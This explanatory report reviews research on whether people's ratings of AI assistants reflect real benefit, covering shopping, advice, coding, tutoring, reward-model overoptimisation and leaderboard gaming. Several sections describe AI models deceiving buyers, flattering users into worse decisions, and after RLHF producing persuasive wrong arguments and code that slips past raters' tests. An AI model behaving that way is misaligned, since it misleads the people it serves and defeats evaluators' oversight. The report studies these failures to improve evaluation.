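Liang and colleagues scored a decision to buy nothing as 0 and a decision to buy a product that fails the requirement as −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

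| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned items | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally before the result. The spread of the ratings implies that the first chatbot would have had a win rate of about 51% before the result and about 29% after it.

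The ratings changed so much because the first rating depends on what the buyer believes, and the chatbot can change that belief without changing the product. In one of the paper's examples, no television on sale had 8K resolution. The first chatbot claimed that two did, while the second truthfully said that none did. A buyer who is 90% sure that a fairly priced television has 8K resolution expects a score of 0.8 from buying it (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × −1), but gets −1. A buyer who hears the truth buys nothing and gets 0, which is 0.8 less than the misled buyer expects but 1 more than the misled buyer gets.

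Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings of the second, more truthful chatbot correlated with how well their decisions turned out (p = 0.0005). They found no significant correlation for the first chatbot, which misled people (p = 0.47). This makes it harder to use such ratings to find out which assistants are truthful.

The experiment probably makes deception look easier than it is in real shopping. Participants had to rely on the chatbot because they couldn't read product pages or reviews. They also had little to lose, since none of them received a television.

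### Advice about conflicts

Unlike a bad purchase, bad personal advice may never become obvious to the person who received it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They endorsed 47% of a set of deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful actions. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because it matches the average of the results on the study's three datasets.

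Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The first experiment also varied the tone, from warm to machine-like. The second told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. These were the differences between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got the other one:

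| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live chats, the quality ratings imply that the sycophantic chatbot would win about 59% of comparisons. Neither a machine-like tone nor the knowledge that an AI wrote the reply significantly weakened the effect on people's judgment. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic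 one.

This is strong evidence that people can give higher ratings to worse advice, because the researchers assigned the replies at random and measured both ratings and intentions in the same people. But they didn't check later whether participants had made up with anyone. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think the participant should apologise. For the real ones, the researchers had only the participant's side of the story, so some who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

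The experiments also compared only endorsement with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because readers often took them as agreement. A tactful answer that sympathised with the user and also explained the other person's view, which the sycophantic replies rarely mentioned, might have won good ratings without the harm.

Longer studies suggest that pleasant conversations with AI affect people beyond a single quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 adults to use sycophantic, challenging, neutral or no AI for three weeks, and its title gives the main result. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with users lifted their mood by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided it. This mood benefit shrank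 over a month of sessions, and users' psychological and social health didn't improve. A rating given after the first conversation would have reflected the AI's appeal but not these later outcomes.

### Programming and the feeling of speed

Programming answers should be easier to rate, because the user can run the code. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI, and others had either an autocomplete tool, which suggests the next lines of code, or a chat window. The models behind these tools are long obsolete. The researchers recorded how long each task took, how often people accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they found the AI on a scale of 1 to 10.

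| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

Mozannar and colleagues' conclusion that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance is stronger than the table supports. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so the order by preference matches the order by speed for two of the three pairs of models. The orders differ only for the two CodeLlama models, whose acceptance rates could easily differ by chance (p = 0.19). No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed.

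Still, users didn't rate the larger CodeLlama model higher than the smaller one, even though people using its chat version finished tasks about 23% faster than those using the smaller model (margin of error 3% to 39%). Their comments suggest this was because its autocomplete suggestions often ignored the surrounding code and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others. People also rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

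Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and these results matched the task times more closely. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model remained more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it, so the suggestions they keep are better evidence of what helped them. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later without random assignment, got the highest helpfulness rating for chat (6.9, against 6.3 for GPT-3.5), but its users were not significantly faster.

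Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much they have gained. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had cut their completion time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. The trial shows that people can think AI sped them up when it slowed them down. It can't show that people prefer the less useful of two answers, because it compared AI with no AI.

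The slowdown may well be out of date. In a later experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (margin of error from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, since many developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason.

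People report larger gains from AI than these experiments measured. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. The survey and the experiments covered different people, tools and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the error in the self-reports.

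### Learning and group decisions

A student's opinion of a lesson can be a poor guide to how much they learned from it. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models than the programming studies did. In it, 2,383 students took two practice tests for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Between the tests, they received an hour of tutoring from an AI or a person, or no tutoring. The researchers assigned the AI tutors at random and didn't tell students which model they had. In a second study, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise reviews of lesson plans and practice problems written by the same models.

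The experts clearly preferred some models to others, but students' average gains did not differ significantly among the 12 AI tutors that taught both sections of the exam (p = 0.755). Those gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, a difference of about one question in 27. The experts particularly liked Anthropic's three Opus models, which ranked first, sixth and tenth on student learning.

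The experts' judgment may still have been relevant. With about 160 sessions per tutor, a true difference of three points between two tutors, about half of what AI tutoring added over no tutoring, could easily go unnoticed. The experts also judged the lesson plans without seeing the lessons, so they couldn't see how long students would wait for replies. In the quantitative section, students sent more messages when replies came faster, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more learned more.

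Sycophancy can directly harm people who are learning. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners debugged machine-learning programs with an AI assistant. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant did worse, as it reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. Most didn't notice the sycophancy, so they were unlikely to penalise it in their ratings.

People can also prefer one version of an AI assistant when the measured results are equal. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates, and each member had some information that the others lacked. An AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. One version wrote to the whole group and the other wrote privately to each member. With each version, 26 of 46 groups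 agreed on the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 without AI. Participants rated the version that wrote to the whole group more favourably. But with so few groups, one version could still be almost 20 percentage points better than the other. Groups with the higher-rated version also shared slightly more of their private information about the right candidate, although that difference could be chance.

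### Correct answers that don't help

A correct answer may not help the user. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The AI models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

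These figures distinguish factual correctness from usefulness, but they don't include preference ratings. A model tested alone receives a complete description of the case. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, describe them, and then pick out and believe the right part of the reply. If a patient mentions a headache but not the stiff neck that came with it, the assistant can give an answer that suits the headache alone but not the patient's actual condition. Testing the model alone won't reveal this problem, and a doctor comparing two answers to a fully written case will also miss it, because in both situations the description is already complete. The patient may miss it too, since the answer fits everything they said.

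### Where ratings and results agree

In one case, however, experts' preferences seem to match students' experience. Northcutt and colleagues found that the AI tutors whose practice problems experts preferred also had fewer disputes from students about the answers (a rank correlation of 0.77). A dispute doesn't prove an error, but both experts and students could work out the problem and compare their result with the answer key.

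*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a classroom trial in the UK. Students helped by an AI under a human tutor's supervision answered the first question of their next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given a fixed written hint. The supervising tutors praised the AI's suggestions. But the margins of error for the AI and human-tutor groups overlap, and only 17 tutors and 27 students returned the trial's surveys. No one rated one AI tutor against another.

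*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from Claude users on conversations that might distort their beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when a conversation had actually distorted users' value judgments or actions, but stayed above average when it had distorted their view of reality. This is probably because people who have acted on bad advice can regret it, while people who still believe something false have no reason to complain. Users chose whether to give feedback, and nothing was randomly assigned, so other differences between the conversations could also explain the pattern.

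### How near each study comes

This section covers the main studies roughly in order of how close they come to a proper test. They differ most in what they leave out.

| Study | Rating | Measured result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Shoppers rate their chatbot | Suitability and price of the purchase | No real purchases |
| Cheng and colleagues | People rate advice they received | Willingness to repair a conflict | No later behaviour |
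| Mozannar and colleagues | Programmers rate their tool | Time per task | Only three randomised models |
| Córdova and colleagues | Group members rate a facilitator | Right decision | Too few groups |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Experts compare lesson plans | Students' test gains | Ratings of plans, not lessons |
| Becker and colleagues | Developers estimate time saved | Time per task | No second assistant |

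The studies closest to answering this question examined a chatbot with an incentive to mislead and advice designed to flatter, where there was good reason to expect ratings and benefit to conflict. They show that ratings can fail badly as a measure of benefit, but not how often they fail across ordinary requests. Measuring that rate would require a random sample of what people ask, with a follow-up for each answer.

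### When immediate ratings should track usefulness

An immediate rating should track usefulness when the person has already seen most of what the answer will do for them. The whole benefit of a limerick is the pleasure of reading it, so the rating comes close to measuring the outcome. A rating of a spreadsheet formula is nearly as good a measure if the person tries the formula before voting. But a good test doesn't improve the rating if people judge the answer before running the test, as the programmers did when they accepted suggestions and then deleted them.

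Ratings are a better guide to whether an answer leaves people better off when the stakes are low, because the consequences readers can't see are small compared with what they can judge directly. If a recipe turns out badly, the reader has one poor dinner. A mortgage answer written in the same style could be just as pleasant to read but lead to years of extra payments, which the rating can't reflect.

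Harm that comes later is the simplest failure to fix, at least where the result eventually becomes clear. Liang and colleagues found a difference that the first rating had missed just by collecting a second one. This matters for personal advice because people act on it. Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A second rating of such advice is harder to interpret, since someone who took a new job on an assistant's advice never learns how the old one would have gone.

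Asking people to rate answers later may not help detect flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". If someone still believes a month later that they were right about a quarrel, they will probably still approve of the assistant that agreed with them. Detecting flattery requires a judgment from outside the conversation, such as the forum's verdict on the imagined conflicts.

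The useful measure of learning is what people can do without the assistant. Northcutt and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI help without safeguards improved students' mathematics practice but worsened their later work without AI, and another in which people scored higher on a knowledge test after studying with AI. In both cases, students rating the help during practice would have reason to approve of it.

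Users' ratings can miss harm that advice does to other people, even when users rate it with hindsight. A user may be fully informed and remain satisfied for years with advice that led them to treat a friend badly. Because the friend doesn't rate the answer, a study of such advice would have to ask both of them.

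## What happens when models are trained or selected to win ratings

A developer who uses ratings to build an assistant generates many answers, or many versions of a model, and keeps those that score best. An answer can score high because it is good or because it is overrated, so picking the highest scores selects for both. As a result, ratings that are accurate enough on ordinary answers can be badly wrong about the top-scoring ones.

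### Choosing the best-rated of many answers

In this example with invented numbers, an assistant drafts answers to a tax question, and raters score each draft out of 10. Of the drafts, 80% are decent: their true worth is 6, and raters give them 6. Another 19% are good, and raters correctly give them 8. The last 1% rely on a rule the assistant made up. They are worth 0, but they read so well that raters give them 9. The ratings are exactly right for 99% of drafts. The developer now takes several drafts at a time and keeps the highest-rated one, a method called best-of-n.

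| Drafts to choose from | Average rating of the chosen draft | Average true worth | Chance that it relies on the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 10% |
| 30 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 26% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 2.9 | 63% |

Choosing the highest-rated draft improves the answers with up to about eight drafts, mostly by replacing decent drafts with good ones. Beyond that, extra drafts mainly raise the chance that one of them includes an invented rule. The average rating keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see no reason to stop adding drafts.

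Overrating doesn't always do this much damage. If raters' errors are random and unrelated to quality, choosing by rating gives a smaller improvement than the ratings suggest, but still an improvement. When quality and error both follow a bell curve, the real share of the gain is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. True quality falls only if something else is going on, such as a kind of bad answer that is rare overall but common among the top scores.

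### How far developers can push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI gave the classic demonstration of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford enough human comparisons, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised an assistant's answers against a small reward model, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

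Two formulas fitted the large model's score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from its original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly overrating reduces it. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it successfully on 60,000.

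Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Fresh ratings should help too, because a reward model's existing data has the fewest examples of the kinds of answer that training has only just made common. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final score.

The pattern isn't limited to the obsolete GPT-3 models in this experiment, or to reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit methods that train an assistant directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. Developers also lack a reliable formula for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons,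 though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is an attempt to provide one.

Gao and colleagues measured only how badly a reward model can mispredict its raters' choices. Their rater was another model, whose choices counted as correct by definition, so the experiment left out the errors that human raters make. A reward model that predicted people's votes perfectly would still reproduce those errors.

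### Agreement with the user

If overrated answers share a feature, training on ratings will tend to make that feature more common. Agreement with the user is the best-studied example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's crowdworker data on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and being truthful also helped an answer win.

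Sharma and colleagues then used 266 common misconceptions to test whether a reward model would score agreement above truth. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer agreed convincingly and another corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the agreeing answer, because it was the best of 4,096 drafts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

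Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Someone who believes a misconception might be less willing to vote for a correction.

Optimising for the reward model's score had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 drafts made an older Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model more often repeated users' mistakes about poets and gave kinder feedback on texts they said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so the ratings can't have been its only source.

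The most revealing test used a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the draft the reward model scored highest out of 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have chosen a sycophantic draft only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful draft was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

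### Better arguments for wrong answers

An assistant can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people instead of a simulated rater in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In one version, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and in the other, on people's judgments of similar arguments.

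A separate model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. This imitated programmers in a pilot study, who typically checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own.

Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs. Both groups earned bonuses for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

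| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, raters approved of more answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. In one of the reading experiments, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions.

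Raters who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't putting in less effort. But its faulty programs were more tangled and often passed every test the raters thought of. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it usually failed the first test a rater tried. In the reading task, the earlier model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which exposed the mistake. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

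Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Raters in the reading task had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so they couldn't read it all. They also judged one answer at a time, whereas Arena's voters choose between two. Even so, a reward model trained on ordinary Arena votes made wrong answers more persuasive on a task that has little to do with Arena.

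### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found similar effects and explained some of the mixed results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed a standard form of training that, in the ideal case, multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation (a different β from the one in Gao and colleagues' formulas). They proved that sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average e^(βr) than answers that correct it, and falls if they have a lower one.

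Suppose agreeing answers always score one point more than corrections, and the assistant agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training. After training, it will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, those figures would be 3% and 7%. A model that strongly favours the correct answer before training is therefore much less affected. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and behaviour shifted as a result in every setup they tried. They propose penalising agreement in the reward by just enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

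However, the problem may not start with training on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, at stages from the raw model to the released assistant. Raw models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. Most of these gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones when the user named an alternative. Further training begins with example answers, before any preference optimisation, so these results don't show that ratings alone cause the habit.

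Training on feedback can also cause problems other than agreement with the user. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), it raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

Developers of the leading assistants combine ratings with other training signals, so we can't tell from these studies how large the effect is in their products. The best public evidence of its size there is still an accident at OpenAI.

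### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, went wrong. OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers.

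The company then ran offline tests, which try a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it.

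OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

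The user trial couldn't have been an independent check on the new reward signal, because training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up and the trial then counted thumbs-up. If users approve of flattery, as people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did even when it made them less willing to repair a quarrel, then flattery raises both the training score and the trial result. The offline tests and safety checks didn't depend on users' approval, but none of them was designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI reports doubts only from the expert testers.

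It's less certain that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of users' earlier conversations also made the effect worse in some cases. OpenAI didn't report removing the changes one at a time to test their effects.

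OpenAI changed its release rules in response. It said that problems with a model's behaviour, including made-up facts, deception and personality, could now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

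### Luck, taste and quality on leaderboards

OpenAI was deciding whether to release a single update, whereas a company preparing for a leaderboard can test dozens of versions and publish the one with the best score. That version may have won because its answers are better, because they suit voters' tastes, or by chance. The cause is usually a mixture of these, but further tests can help separate them.

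| Why the version came top | New votes on the same version | A check of its facts or of users' results |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | It keeps its lead | Improvement |
| Answers that suit voters' tastes | It keeps its lead | No improvement, or a decline |
| Luck | Its lead disappears | No improvement |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew attention to how much of this testing was private, so that developers could withhold disappointing scores. It counted 27 anonymous variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site between January and March 2025. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena.

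The disagreement over how much this helps is mostly about how much of the gain comes from luck. The paper illustrated the advantage with a simulation, and put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena replied that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error, and that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Arena argued that helping a developer find the variant that is really better is "part of a benchmark's job". It put the gain from luck at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

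A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Against evenly matched opponents, a score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and one from 1,000 votes about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will, on average, score about two standard errors too high, which is 13 points with 3,000 votes and 22 with 1,000. These are small differences on Arena's scale, but a 10-point lead has made headlines.

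The Cohere team also tried this in practice by entering the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is less likely to be luck, although the scores can't show whether the better version was more accurate or just more likeable.

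### Llama 4

Meta's entry for Llama 4 is the clearest case of a model built for voters' tastes. Arena said that Meta had entered a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer, in a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. Meta's launch announcement, also on Willison's site, had advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

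Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

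Meta said it experimented with many versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But anyone who chose Maverick because of the Arena score of 1,417 got a different version from the one that received that score.

More votes on the experimental version wouldn't have revealed the problem, because voters liked it. The two rankings also don't show that its extra appeal came entirely from presentation, since the longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted. Finding out would require comparing the two versions' accuracy, or what people achieved with each.

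### Training on a leaderboard's data

Companies with more models on Arena also see more of what its users ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, against 3.3% for Reka, a small startup. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

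Arena also objected that the paper understated the share of open models, which Arena put at 40.9%. The two figures are closer than they seem, because adding the 8.9% for fully open-source models to the paper's 29.7% gives 38.6%.

Past Arena prompts are useful to developers because users repeat some of them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, in which an AI judges answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

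| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper takes the contrast as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model got better at Arena's questions but not in general. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but MMLU doesn't measure whether an explanation is clearer or a plan is better organised. The model might have learned to serve Arena's users well, learned to write what the judge scores highly, or both. Arena also objected that no people voted in this experiment. ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched those from Arena votes, but that match might not hold for models trained on Arena data.

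### What Arena changed

After the Llama 4 episode, Arena tightened its rules for matching scores to models. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a score published shortly before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

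Arena tries to correct lucky scores by collecting new votes. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it planned to mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025, Arena went further and began marking the score of every model that had been voted on anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model had enough new votes.

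New votes completely remove the effect of earlier luck only if Arena discards the old votes. If it pools them, a model that was 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 8 points too high after another 2,000. New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes, however many Arena collects.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. Arena's 2026 policy does neither, so an outsider who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of forty.

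## Setting an acceptance threshold: comparator, margin and number of votes

An acceptance threshold is the rating result a model must reach before someone treats it as good enough for a stated purpose. To set one, a developer has to decide what to compare the model with, how large a difference matters and how many votes to collect. It should decide these before voting starts, because afterwards it can usually find some comparison that its model passes.

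As a running example with invented numbers, suppose a company's assistant answers customers' tax questions. The company has built a new version that costs half as much to run, and will switch to it if customers like its answers about as much as the old ones.

### What to compare the model with

The comparator should be whatever the model would replace. For the tax company, that is the version it already runs. Someone choosing between two companies' assistants needs to compare them with each other, and a business that might give work to an AI agent instead of a freelancer needs to compare the agent with the freelancer.

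A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the tax company accepts any version that wins at least 45% of decisive votes against its predecessor, and five versions in a row only just pass. Each step lowers the log-odds of winning by 0.2, so under the Bradley–Terry formula the fifth version would win only 27% of decisive votes against the original. To catch this, the company can also compare every new version with the same old version.

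Comparing AI with professionals costs more because someone has to pay the professionals to do the work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI based tasks in 44 occupations on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. They found in October 2025 that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their finished work, and models have improved considerably since. Parity on GDPval means that a model's work is as good as the professional's, which corresponds to a 50% win rate in head-to-head comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win.

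The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI with paid professionals, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and mark it as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. An AI that reproduced the professional's work exactly would therefore have an automation rate of 100%, but would win only 50% of head-to-head comparisons.

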